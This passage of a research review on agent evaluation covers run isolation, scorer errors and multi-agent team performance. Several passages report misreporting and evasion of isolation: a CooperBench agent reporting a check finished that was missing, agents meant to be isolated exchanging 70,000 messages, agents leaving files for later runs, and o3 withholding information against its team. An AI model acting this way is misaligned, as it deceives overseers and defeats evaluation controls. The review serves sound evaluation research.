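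With a real agent, a short delay in the middle of a run may not matter, because the write can finish while the model composes its next reply. A delay is most likely to affect actions just before the endpoint, and some agents may leave more of their work until then.

Scoring a run as soon as the agent stops could change which of two agents looks better. Suppose each agent submits a change that eventually succeeds in 80% of runs. One always waits and reads the record back before stopping, so it scores 80% even with immediate scoring. The other scores only 40%, because in half of its runs it stops as soon as the service confirms the request, before the change takes effect. An evaluator may well want to reward checking, but should then make it an explicit part of the task.

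### What ten benchmarks document

Casheekar and Tangirala also reviewed the public papers and official documentation of ten agent benchmarks as of August 15, 2026. They looked for a rule on unfinished work, a rule on resetting or deliberately keeping data, and evidence that runs are separate. "Partial" means the sources give a rule, but its scope or the evidence for it is incomplete.

| Benchmark | What agents work on | Unfinished work | Reset or retention | Evidence of separation |
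|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Websites | Not reported | Explicit | Partial |
| WorkArena | Office work in a browser | Not reported | Explicit | Partial |
| OSWorld | Desktop computers | Not reported | Explicit | Partial |
| SWE-bench | Software bugs | Partial | Explicit | Explicit |
| τ-bench | Customer service | Not applicable | Explicit | Explicit |
| ToolSandbox | Tool use in conversation | Not applicable | Explicit | Partial |
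| TheAgentCompany | Jobs in a simulated company | Not reported | Partial | Partial |
| RE-Bench | AI research | Not reported | Partial | Partial |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | Not reported | Explicit | Partial |
| AgentCanary | Agent security | Partial | Explicit | Explicit |

No benchmark had an explicit rule for unfinished work, and six did not report how they handle it. RE-Bench, for example, lets agents start long computations and background processes, but its public sources don't explain what happens to those still running when the time budget ends. If a process can still change a file that the scorer reads, the score may depend on whether the process or the scorer finishes first. Unfinished work was not an issue for τ-bench and ToolSandbox, because the tools that change their data are ordinary Python functions that finish before the agent's next step.

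All ten benchmarks describe some kind of reset or retention, but only three give explicit evidence that runs are separate. The other seven don't fully explain what their cleanup covers or how anyone checks that it worked. OSWorld returns its virtual machine (a simulated computer) to a saved state before each task, but its documentation doesn't cover services outside that machine.

The review's counts don't represent agent benchmarks in general, because Casheekar and Tangirala chose the ten benchmarks to illustrate different ways in which effects can outlast a run. Only one person assigned the codes. A benchmark may have good safeguards that its public documents don't mention, so "not reported" is a reason to ask its developers, not proof of a faulty score.

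Several of the codes for resets rely on an earlier audit, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced a checklist for agent benchmarks. The audit found flaws in widely used benchmarks that could misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. The checklist already covers whether anything remains from earlier runs, but a benchmark can pass that check and still score a run while its last action is pending.

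### Which setups share data between runs

Whether runs are separate depends on the software the evaluator uses as well as on the benchmark. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 14 setups in public code repositories by reading the code and configuration files and testing a few of the possible connections between runs.

Wu and colleagues examined a widely available WebArena setup in which separate browser sessions connect to the same websites and use shared account settings, so anything one run writes on those sites may be visible to another. The software reduces this risk by respecting dependencies between tasks and not running repeats in parallel, but a lasting change made in one run can still affect a later one. They found this possible route in the code and did not demonstrate that information had passed between runs this way.

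Their test of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, did show interference at the scoring stage. Repeated attempts at the same task shared one workspace, so one attempt could overwrite another's files even though the result files had different names. Two agents could therefore work in complete isolation and still affect each other's scores.

Other setups kept runs apart. The retail version of τ-bench created independent data for each run. When Harbor ran on Docker, a common system for running containers, it gave each session its own network, and an attempt to connect two sessions directly failed. The Docker templates that the evaluation framework Inspect generates switch off the network altogether.

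By contrast, mini-SWE-agent's default Docker setup put separate containers on a shared network, and Wu and colleagues confirmed that information could pass between them. Disabling the network stopped this. The explicit evidence that SWE-bench keeps runs separate comes from the documentation for its official software, so an evaluator who runs the same tasks with a different scaffold needs to check that scaffold's network settings too.

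Some newer benchmarks include steps to keep runs separate or to make sure a run has ended before it is scored. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which measures unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, starts each of its 9,600 runs in a fresh container and uses a separate configuration folder to keep conversations and cached material from carrying over. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which agents build other agents, halts the builder's container before the scoring environment starts. Otherwise, a background process could keep running after the agent that started it had finished, and reach the scorer.

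Evaluators who can't fully separate runs can still state which parts are separate. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents use memory across sessions, isolates the files in each container but not the network, which the agent needs to reach its model. If file isolation is unavailable, the software records a failure instead of running the agent. Audits of the file isolation, added after an earlier leak, found no evidence that agents had read hidden benchmark files, but the paper doesn't claim that the network was isolated.

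### When separation fails in practice

Carry-over between runs has happened in real tests. Casheekar and Tangirala cite an August 2026 report by UK AISI that one agent had left instructions and files which later runs found and used. The forum post *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* relays Anthropic's observation that, in tests on the open web, some commercial websites turn search queries into lasting public pages. An agent's searches can therefore leave traces of its ideas about a task for later agents to find, and deleting the container after each run doesn't remove those pages.

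Separation also failed in a July 2026 evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Such runs are not independent attempts by single agents, even if each has its own run number. A success may depend on what other agents contributed, so it doesn't show what one agent could have done alone.

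Even one-way carry-over can greatly raise a score. Suppose an agent working alone solves a task 20% of the time, and every agent after the first success can copy the solution. On average, 64% of the runs in a series of ten would succeed. An evaluator who assumed the runs were separate would think the agent's success rate working alone was more than three times what it is.

When runs are connected, metrics that assume independence, such as pass^k, lose their usual meaning. The evaluator can treat each group of connected runs as one observation, or use statistical methods that allow for the connections. In the replay, grouping reduced 400 runs to 200 pairs. This avoided counting A and B as separate evidence, though it did not stop A from changing B.

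Sometimes the evaluator wants to study how one run affects the next. If an assistant remembers its user from one day to the next, it makes sense to score the whole series of sessions, because resetting its memory each time would mean testing a different product.

### Keeping a record of unfinished work

A normal log shows that an agent requested a change, but often not whether the change later happened. Casheekar and Tangirala therefore propose an open-effects record, a list of every operation or resource that may still matter after the endpoint. The software adds an entry when an action starts something that could stay active, change later or reach another run. For the delivery address, the entry might look like this five seconds after the endpoint:

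| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and task | Run A, address change |
| Initiating event | Last tool call, 10:02:00, new address for order 5512 |
| Resource and controller | Order record, controlled by the database service |
| Observation handle | Request number 881 |
| Effect status | Pending |
| Possible transition | Applied or rejected within the next minute |
| Cross-run scope | Any run that uses the same database |
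| Verification | Service checked at 10:02:05; request still pending |
| Analysis disposition | Unresolved |

The observation handle lets the evaluator query the service about this exact request later, without relying on the agent's report. If a check at 10:03:00 shows that the service has applied the change, the first result is final. But the new address is still in the database, so the evaluator has to restore and check the record before the next run, or treat the two runs as connected.

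The record keeps an effect's actual status separate from how the evaluator treats it in the analysis. For instance, grouping two runs doesn't finish a pending write. The record also has different statuses for a requested cancellation and a completed one.

Software around the agent's tools can create many of these entries automatically, and the agent can report others. But an empty record doesn't prove that nothing is pending, since an agent may start a process that no tool reports. The evaluator can find some missing entries by checking the operating system and the services' logs. No record can be complete on the open internet, so the evaluator has to state which systems the record covers.

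Casheekar and Tangirala illustrate the record with a write from their replay, but they report no trial on a working benchmark. The amount of work would vary widely between tests. For a coding task with no outside network access, it may be enough to show that the container and its files belong to one run, that the relevant processes have ended, and that no later run reuses the data. A test with several online accounts would take much more work.

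The record also doesn't replace safety controls. If an agent has started something harmful, waiting to see whether it succeeds could allow the harm to happen. The evaluator should stop the agent, even though the test then won't show what the outcome would have been.

### A scorer that changed the data it graded

The scorer can also change the result after a run ends. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found a case of this in τ-bench, one of the three benchmarks with explicit evidence of separation.

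τ-bench grades a run by comparing the agent's final database with the one a correct solution would produce. Its scoring function hashes the agent's database, resets it, carries out the correct solution in it and hashes the result. The comparison gives the right answer, but the function does not restore the agent's data afterwards.

This does no harm in the benchmark's own software, which uses the first answer and doesn't read the database again. But Chen's software scored each run separately after the session had ended, when the database already held the correct solution. The scorer therefore compared the correct solution with itself, so even an agent that said goodbye without changing anything passed the database check.

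The recorded success rate over 4,320 runs was 94.3%. Chen then replayed each agent's recorded tool calls on a clean database and scored the results again, and the rate fell to 65.5%. The replay reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool replies exactly, which is good evidence that it recreated what the agents had done. The rescoring changed 1,244 passes to failures and no failures to passes.

The error also distorted the comparison between models, because it raised their scores by different amounts, from 24 to 34 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest recorded score, 98.0%, just ahead of Qwen3.7-Plus at 97.7%. After the correction, Qwen3.7-Plus scored 73.1% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash about 64%.

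Simple tests of the scorer can catch such errors. Chen used eight, including these:

- Scoring a run must not change the data.
- Scoring it twice must give the same answer and leave the same data.
- An agent that does nothing must fail.
- The reference solution must pass.

When Chen deliberately put faults into scorers, these tests found 54 of the 57 that clearly changed how the scorer behaved. The three misses were the same fault in three scorers, each of which hid an internal error. The success rate may differ for faults that arise naturally. The method also didn't transfer to a second, independently built benchmark. Still, running a do-nothing agent takes very little effort and would have exposed the inflated scores immediately.

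Scorers can also be wrong about data that is final and undisturbed. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In most of these cases, the scorer had rejected a successful run, and in the rest, the task was broken. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it doesn't show how many recorded successes were wrong. Scoring the runs later wouldn't correct this kind of error, because a scorer that rejects a valid solution would still reject it.

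### Many runs at once

Runs can affect one another without exchanging any data if they share machines or a connection to the model. Traffic from other customers can slow a model's replies, and so can an evaluator's own parallel runs. With enough parallel runs, some calls to the model time out, and those failures may harm one side of a comparison more than the other.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* how this could happen in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. Three of the nine agents play werewolves, who choose a victim each night. The other side has only one witch, who can save the victim or poison a player. If a call to the model fails, the game software substitutes a safe legal move. The witch may therefore skip her turn when her call fails, but when one werewolf's call fails, the others can still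 choose a victim.

If 5% of calls failed independently, the witch would lose 5% of her turns, but the werewolves would lose only about 0.01% of theirs (0.05³), because all three would have to fail together. The werewolves would win more often, and an evaluator could mistake this for better strategy. Under real load, failures are likely to cluster, so the werewolves would lose more turns than this calculation suggests, but the witch would probably still lose a larger share of hers.

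Teams of agents in other tests could have the same weakness. If one agent writes code and another reviews it, a timeout in the reviewer may let a mistake through, whereas a writer that times out may get another chance on its next step. The effect depends on how the scaffold handles a failure in each role, which the evaluator needs to know before comparing teams.

An average error rate can hide differences between conditions. For example, 1% of model calls might fail when an agent works alone and 6% when it works in a team, because the team makes more calls at once. With equal numbers of calls in each condition, the overall error rate would be 3.5%. Gao and colleagues therefore log errors, retries, substitute moves and the number of simultaneous runs for each condition. They analyse a condition separately if its error rate differs substantially from the others.

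They saw no failed model calls in their own tests with either 4 or 32 simultaneous runs, so timeouts are unlikely to explain their main results. But the side opposing the werewolves won 39% of 200 games with 4 simultaneous runs and 30% of 100 games with 32. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 2, so the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a large effect of load through something other than timeouts.

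After finding a failed call in the log, the evaluator has to decide whether to repeat the run. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on electrical engineering tasks, repeats a run only if the infrastructure caused the failure, for example through a dropped connection. It doesn't repeat a run in which the agent gave a poor answer while everything else was working. Repeating those runs would make the result a best-of-N score and make the agent look more reliable than it is.

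The benchmark also records the number of attempts and the reason for each retry, and it reports scores with and without infrastructure retries. A large gap between the two scores would show that the model service was unreliable during the test. An evaluator comparing agents working alone with agents in teams could use both scores for each condition to check whether infrastructure failures account for part of the difference.

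## Do teammates raise or lower an agent's task performance?

Evaluators usually test an agent alone, but companies increasingly run agents in teams, where one agent might plan the work and others carry it out. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list evaluating such teams among the gaps in current methods. In the experiments so far, team scores have ranged from less than an eighth of a single agent's score to nearly double it, depending on the task and how the agents work together.

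### What a team has to beat

A team of four agents can solve more tasks than one agent without benefiting from cooperation, because it makes more attempts and uses more computation. Suppose one agent has a 30% chance of solving a task. Four copies working separately have a 76% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁴). If the user can recognise the right answer, a team of four has to beat 76% to show a benefit from cooperation, so a team that scores 60% does worse than four agents working separately, even though it doubles the success rate of one agent.

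The 76% figure assumes that all tasks are equally hard for the agent. If the agent solves half of the tasks 60% of the time and never solves the other half, its average is still 30%, but at least one of four attempts succeeds on only 49% of tasks ((1 − 0.4⁴)/2). The team that scores 60% would then show a real benefit. Evaluators therefore need either the agent's success rate on each task or the results of actual independent attempts.

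A team should also be compared with alternatives that have the same budget. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes the choice as spending a fixed amount of computation on either one stronger agent or several agents in parallel. A complete test would give the same budget to one agent, a set of independent attempts and a team. None of the main comparisons below includes all three along with a way to pick the best independent attempt.

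Evaluators also have to decide which tokens count toward a limit. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Each member of a team has to read its own instructions and messages, so a limit on total tokens would mostly penalise the team for repeated reading. Yang and Shi limit only the tokens that the agents write, which favours the team because its owner still has to pay for the tokens it reads.

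### Ways to combine agents

The simplest arrangement is to make several independent attempts at a task and choose one. This helps because different attempts fail in different ways. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), a component called Behavior Judge chose among several attempts at each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. This raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.6% to 69.9%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 49.8% to 60.2%. Choosing from a mix of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempts gave the best result, 72.6%, about the same as the 72.36% reported for humans.

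When nobody can tell which attempt is right, a common substitute is self-consistency, which takes the most frequent answer. On a yes-or-no question, the majority of three voters is right 65% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only 22% of the time if each is right 30% of the time. Repeated attempts can also be unsafe outside a test, since four agents that each try to refund a customer may send four refunds.

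A coordinator can divide a task among workers so that they search different sources at the same time, then compare their reports and catch mistakes. But the coordinator has to fit what it knows into short instructions, and a worker that gets a poor instruction may competently complete the wrong task. The coordinator may also divide a task that one agent could have finished in three steps.

Peers message each other directly, with nobody in charge. A programmer can warn a colleague that a function is about to change without waiting for a coordinator to pass the warning on. But the number of pairs who can talk grows quickly, from 3 in a team of three to 45 in a team of ten. Messages may also arrive too late, or the sender may promise work and never do it.

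In a debate, agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. An agent may spot an error that another missed, but it may also give up a correct answer because the others disagree. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting question on which peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view.

Debate has a weak record when token budgets are equal. Yang and Shi review earlier work in which self-consistency often beats debate with the same token budget. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Tran and Kiela in which a single agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest.

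### Which tasks benefit from a team

The broadest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: independent agents, a coordinator with workers, peers who debate, and a hybrid of the last two. With six benchmarks, this gave 260 combinations. These are the average success rates on five of the benchmarks:

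| Benchmark | Type of work | One agent | Independent agents | Coordinator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software bugs | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

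On the sixth, Terminal-Bench, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks, independent agents 35.0%, and a coordinator with workers 27.8%.

Financial research suits a team because agents can do its parts separately. One agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third studies the effect on operations. A single agent in the study went through these sources one after another and covered them less fully.

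In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a team, a coordinator assigned one worker to look up the recipe, which took only one step, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third worker did anything necessary. The team used tokens on messages and had fewer left for the task.

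The software in this study joined the independent agents' outputs without voting or comparing them, so a correct answer could end up beside several wrong ones. Their 17.0% on PlanCraft therefore doesn't show how well the best of several attempts would do, and the study can't show that the finance teams would beat that baseline.

The budgets may also have been unequal. Kim and colleagues say they matched the maximum number of iterations and the average number of reasoning tokens, but a single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while independent agents took 11.4 and hybrid teams took 44.3. Some of the gain on financial research may therefore come from extra work. Extra work can't explain the losses on PlanCraft, where the teams did worse despite taking more turns.

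The results for software bugs are less certain than they appear in the table. Each combination used only 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which gives a typical margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Averaging over eight models reduces the noise only partly, because all eight attempted the same 20 tasks. It is safer to conclude that teams brought no clear benefit on these tasks than that they did harm.

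A model's role in the team can also matter. For web research tasks, Kim and colleagues built teams that mixed stronger and weaker models from the same company. In teams with a coordinator, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one in all three model families. An evaluator who upgrades only the coordinator may therefore underestimate what a team can do.

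### Does a strong agent gain less from teammates?

Kim and colleagues propose that teammates tend to raise the score when a single agent solves less than about 45% of tasks, and tend to lower it when the agent solves more. This is plausible because an agent that already succeeds most of the time has little to gain from teammates but still has to put effort into coordinating with them. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the rule correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, counting only the best of the four teams in each.

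The statistical support is weaker than this suggests. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be alike. When Kim and colleagues accounted for this, the effect behind the rule was no longer statistically significant. The link between an agent's score when working alone and the whole system's score remained significant, but it shows that better agents make better systems, not that they gain less from teammates.

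There is also a more basic problem with comparing a team's gain to the score of one agent. The gain is the team's score minus the single agent's score. If bad luck lowers the single agent's score by five points, it raises the apparent gain by five points. Weak agents will then seem to benefit more from teammates even if teammates help every agent equally. Yang and Shi show that, in a large sample with independent errors, the slope of the gain against the single agent's score approaches:

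slope = λβ − (1 − λ)

Here β is the true slope, and λ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences in ability. If β is zero and λ is 0.8, the estimated slope is −0.2. An agent that scores ten points higher would appear to gain two points less from a team, even though ability and gain are unrelated. Yang and Shi avoid this by measuring a model's ability and its gain on different tasks.

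They tested the rule on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools and can change a device's settings. The team of agents had one that coordinated and spoke to the customer, one that used the company's database, and one that advised on company policy. All three were copies of the same model. The main comparisons used models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with 150 conversations each for the single agent and the team.

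For each model and type of customer, Yang and Shi first measured how much a single agent wrote without a limit. They then limited the whole team to four times the amount that was enough for three quarters of those conversations. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and customer type that passed basic technical checks, and about equally well in the other. In the main analysis, the team scored 28 percentage points lower on average (95% confidence interval 12 to 44).

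The 45% rule predicted that teams would help in two telecom combinations, where the single agents solved 32.7% and 34.0% of tasks, but the teams scored 13 and 22 points lower. In three low-scoring combinations, even teams with no limit on writing at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times its typical number of tokens.

Gemini 3 Flash's success rate dropped the most, from 91.3% alone to 10.7% as a team on the telecom tasks. The team ran out of budget in 68% of its conversations. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the team succeeded in only 33% of the conversations it finished.

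But this team had a serious design fault. Its coordinator never saw the definitions of the database agent's tools, and it sometimes ordered actions that used nonexistent tools or the wrong labels for the data. Of the orders to change data, the database agent carried out only 25% exactly as written. Yang and Shi later gave the coordinator the definitions, and the share rose to 72% in a small trial, but they didn't repeat the main experiment. The study is good evidence against this team but much weaker evidence against a well-designed one.

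The result can also depend on which model simulates the customer. On airline tasks, GPT-5-nano's team scored about the same as the single agent. When Yang and Shi used a different model to simulate the customer, the team gained ten points. An evaluator who tested only with the second model could conclude that the team was better.

### Two programmers and one codebase

Much real work requires agents to build separate parts that fit together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each of two agents had to add a different feature to the same program. They worked on separate copies and could message each other, but neither could see the other's code. Software then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features.

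Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features alone. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so the pairs did worse even though they could take twice as many actions in total. Khatua and colleagues repaired trivial merge conflicts automatically, so formatting differences explain little of the loss.

In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop may come from having more features to build, since each agent normally adds one. If every feature had the same independent chance of success, the two-agent result would imply success rates of about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual rates were well below these, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

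The agents used up to a fifth of their steps to communicate. Turning off messages made no statistically significant difference to success, though messages reduced merge conflicts. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed which values their code should use. The merged program had no conflicting edits but still failed the tests.

Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand to find the main cause:

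- In 42%, an agent ignored what its partner had clearly said it was doing.
- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised.
- In 26%, the agents failed to exchange needed information, for example because one didn't answer a question.

The separate workspaces made all of these problems harder to catch. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner had no way to see the code and verify the report. Teams that share their code while they work might do much better, but the study didn't test any.

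Some pairs coordinated well. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of pairs that sent a plan in the first turn and 51.5% of those that didn't. This doesn't prove that planning early reduced conflicts, because agents that plan early may also be better in other ways. This would be easy to test by instructing half of the pairs to start with a plan.

### When helping costs nothing

Agents may also fail as a team because they don't share what they know. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (April 2026) removed almost every other obstacle to cooperation. Ten copies of a model played a 20-round game and were told to maximise the group's total revenue. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information that other agents might hold. A public list showed who held each piece. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept its own copy.

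The best policy is simple: ask for every missing piece, send every piece that others request, and submit a task as soon as it is complete. A scripted program that followed this policy finished 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues ran the game five times with each of eight models and compared the averages with the program's result:

| Model | Normal game | Software answers all requests | Software makes all requests |
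|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 89.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 92.1% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 95.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 25.6% | 86.4% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 14.4% | 30.1% |

OpenAI's o3 scored far below the weaker o3-mini in the normal game. It reached 94.9% when software answered every request, so it could ask for information and finish tasks, but it scored 15.2% when software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them. In its written reasoning, o3 often treated information as something to bargain with, although the rules gave it no reason to. Explicit withholding or bargaining appeared in 39.3% of its private notes, but in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

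Yadav and colleagues also attribute o3-mini's low score in the last column to withholding, but this is harder to accept because o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests in the normal game. Requests went automatically to every agent that held a piece, which may have given o3-mini more messages than it could handle well. The experiment clearly separates answering requests from making them, but an agent can fail to answer without refusing to help.

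A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output. Stating the best policy in the instructions raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's. An evaluator who tested o3 only in the normal game would therefore greatly underestimate what ten copies could do with slightly different incentives or instructions.

Yadav and colleagues measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. The correlation between the models' ratings and the group's performance was 0.16 (p = 0.71). With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the study couldn't reliably detect even a fairly strong relationship. The results show that a more capable model can cooperate much worse than a weaker one, but not that capability is generally unrelated to cooperation.

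The percentages can't show whether a team does better than one agent either, because they measure each group against a perfect script and the game has no version in which one agent holds all the information.

### What goes wrong inside a team

Cemri and colleagues proposed a classification of team failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). It has 14 types of failure in three groups, according to *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the dataset contains 1,642 recorded runs from seven software frameworks, and a language model labelled the failures.

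The first group covers faults in the system's design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. It includes Yang and Shi's coordinator, which had to order actions without seeing the tools. The second group covers misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's message or withholding information. It includes most of the failures in CooperBench and o3's bargaining.

The third group is poor checking. In a second forecasting case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, so the team produced a confident probability based on very little. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the classification to its own agents and found incorrect checking in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs, compared with 14% of its successful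 ones.

Counts of these failures don't show how much each one lowers a team's score. A single agent can also misread its instructions, stop too early or miss its own mistakes. To explain why a team does worse than one agent, an evaluator has to compare how often each makes the same error, or fix one fault and rerun the team. Yadav and colleagues did something close to this by automating one side of the exchange.

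*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the classification misses some failures of agents that keep private information for different owners, because it came from teams that share a coordinator and a workspace. *Maat* (2026) warns that the percentages for each type of failure differ between versions, so the categories are more useful than the exact percentages.

Better models may not remove these failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as arguing that good teams need good organisation, because even skilled individuals can fail without it. The results for o3 make this plausible, but none of the comparisons here used the strongest models of autumn 2026. Newer models may coordinate better, but nobody can tell from their individual scores alone.

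### What one agent's score says about a team

A low score for one agent doesn't show that a team will fail. If the agent succeeds occasionally, repeated attempts may be enough. If it fails every time because the task is too large for one agent, repeating the attempt won't help, but dividing the task might. The financial research results show how much a team can help when the parts of a task are separate. A developer therefore needs evidence about both repeated attempts and teams before concluding from a single-agent test that a model is safe.

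A high score for an agent working alone doesn't show that a team of agents will succeed. An agent that can write a feature may still fail to put the code where it told its teammates it would. A company that plans to use several agents needs to test them together, with the same tools and messaging they will have in practice.

A team's score is also poor evidence about its members, because a team may fail even when some members could have solved the task alone, or succeed because of a single member. For a safety decision, a low team score is reassuring only if the evaluators made a serious effort to build a good team. They should at least give the agents the relevant tool definitions, try several ways of dividing the work, and compare the team's result with one selected from independent attempts by a reliable method. Agents can also form a team without anyone planning it, as they did in the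 July evaluation at OpenAI, so testing only the teams a developer intends to use could miss an important capability.

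## Does the presence of other agents change how an agent does its own work?

Other agents can also affect an agent that has to do a whole task itself. For example, an agent repairing the login code may read about a second agent in its instructions, find that agent's repair in a shared folder, or exchange messages with it.

### What each treatment adds to the prompt

If the second agent doesn't touch the first one's files, it can only affect the first through the text that the model reads. The three treatments change that text in different ways:

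| Treatment | What the model reads in addition | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mere presence | A sentence saying that a peer exists | The task may now look like a contest or an inspection |
| Visible answers | One or more answers, right or wrong | The model has new information about the task |
| Conversation | The peers' messages and its own replies | The model has new information, a record of its own statements, and far more text |

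Longer input could cause some of these effects even when no other agent is present. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could find all the relevant information. It also fell when the experimenters replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, and when they masked it so the models couldn't attend to it.

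*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes the evidence from masking. In a retrieval task with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, accuracy was 96% to 99% when the model could see the filler and 48% to 54% when the filler was masked. In training, a model never encounters the long gaps that masking leaves in the text, so the gaps themselves may lower accuracy. But visible filler can also lower accuracy. On a general knowledge test, about 4,000 tokens of neutral text lowered one small model's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, while the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%.

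The harm from extra text therefore depends on its content as well as its length. An experiment on conversation needs a comparison group that has no peer but reads about as much text on the same subject.

### Telling an agent that a peer exists

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) cites *Peer-preservation in frontier models* (Potter et al., 2026) as evidence that a peer's presence changes a model's behaviour. A change in behaviour doesn't show that the model has become better or worse at its task.

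The best evidence on accuracy comes from Shehata and Li's *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026). They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to find an identification code by following three linked facts through a system log. The prompt always began with a wrong code, presented as a preliminary guess. They placed this puzzle in text from three benchmarks but didn't score the benchmarks' own tasks.

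In one condition, the prompt mentioned no other agents. In a second, it announced that one named AI auditor would check the answer, without saying what the auditor thought. In the others, it announced two or more auditors and claimed that they all agreed on the wrong code. These are GPT-5.4's results:

| Background text | No auditor | One auditor, no opinion given | Two auditors who favour the wrong code |
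|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 100% | At least 96% | 43% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | At least 96% | 23% |
| Multi-Challenge | 98% | 25% | 9% |

Mentioning a single auditor with no stated opinion in the prompt changed accuracy by at most four points in eight of the nine combinations of model and background text. Shehata and Li conclude that the claimed agreement lowers accuracy, and that presence alone doesn't. But in the ninth combination, GPT-5.4 on Multi-Challenge, accuracy fell from 98% to 25%, a drop far too large to be chance.

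The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the auditors' presence from the effect of their agreement, because adding a second auditor also changed what the auditors supposedly believed. A condition with two auditors and no stated opinion would have separated the two effects. The single-auditor condition didn't test presence alone either, because the prompt gave the auditor the job of correcting logical errors, and GPT-5.4 may have left some of the work to it.

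The experiment was also poorly suited to finding a benefit, because a model that already scores 98% or 100% alone has almost no room to improve. It could therefore have missed an effect like social facilitation, psychologists' term for people sometimes performing better in front of an audience.

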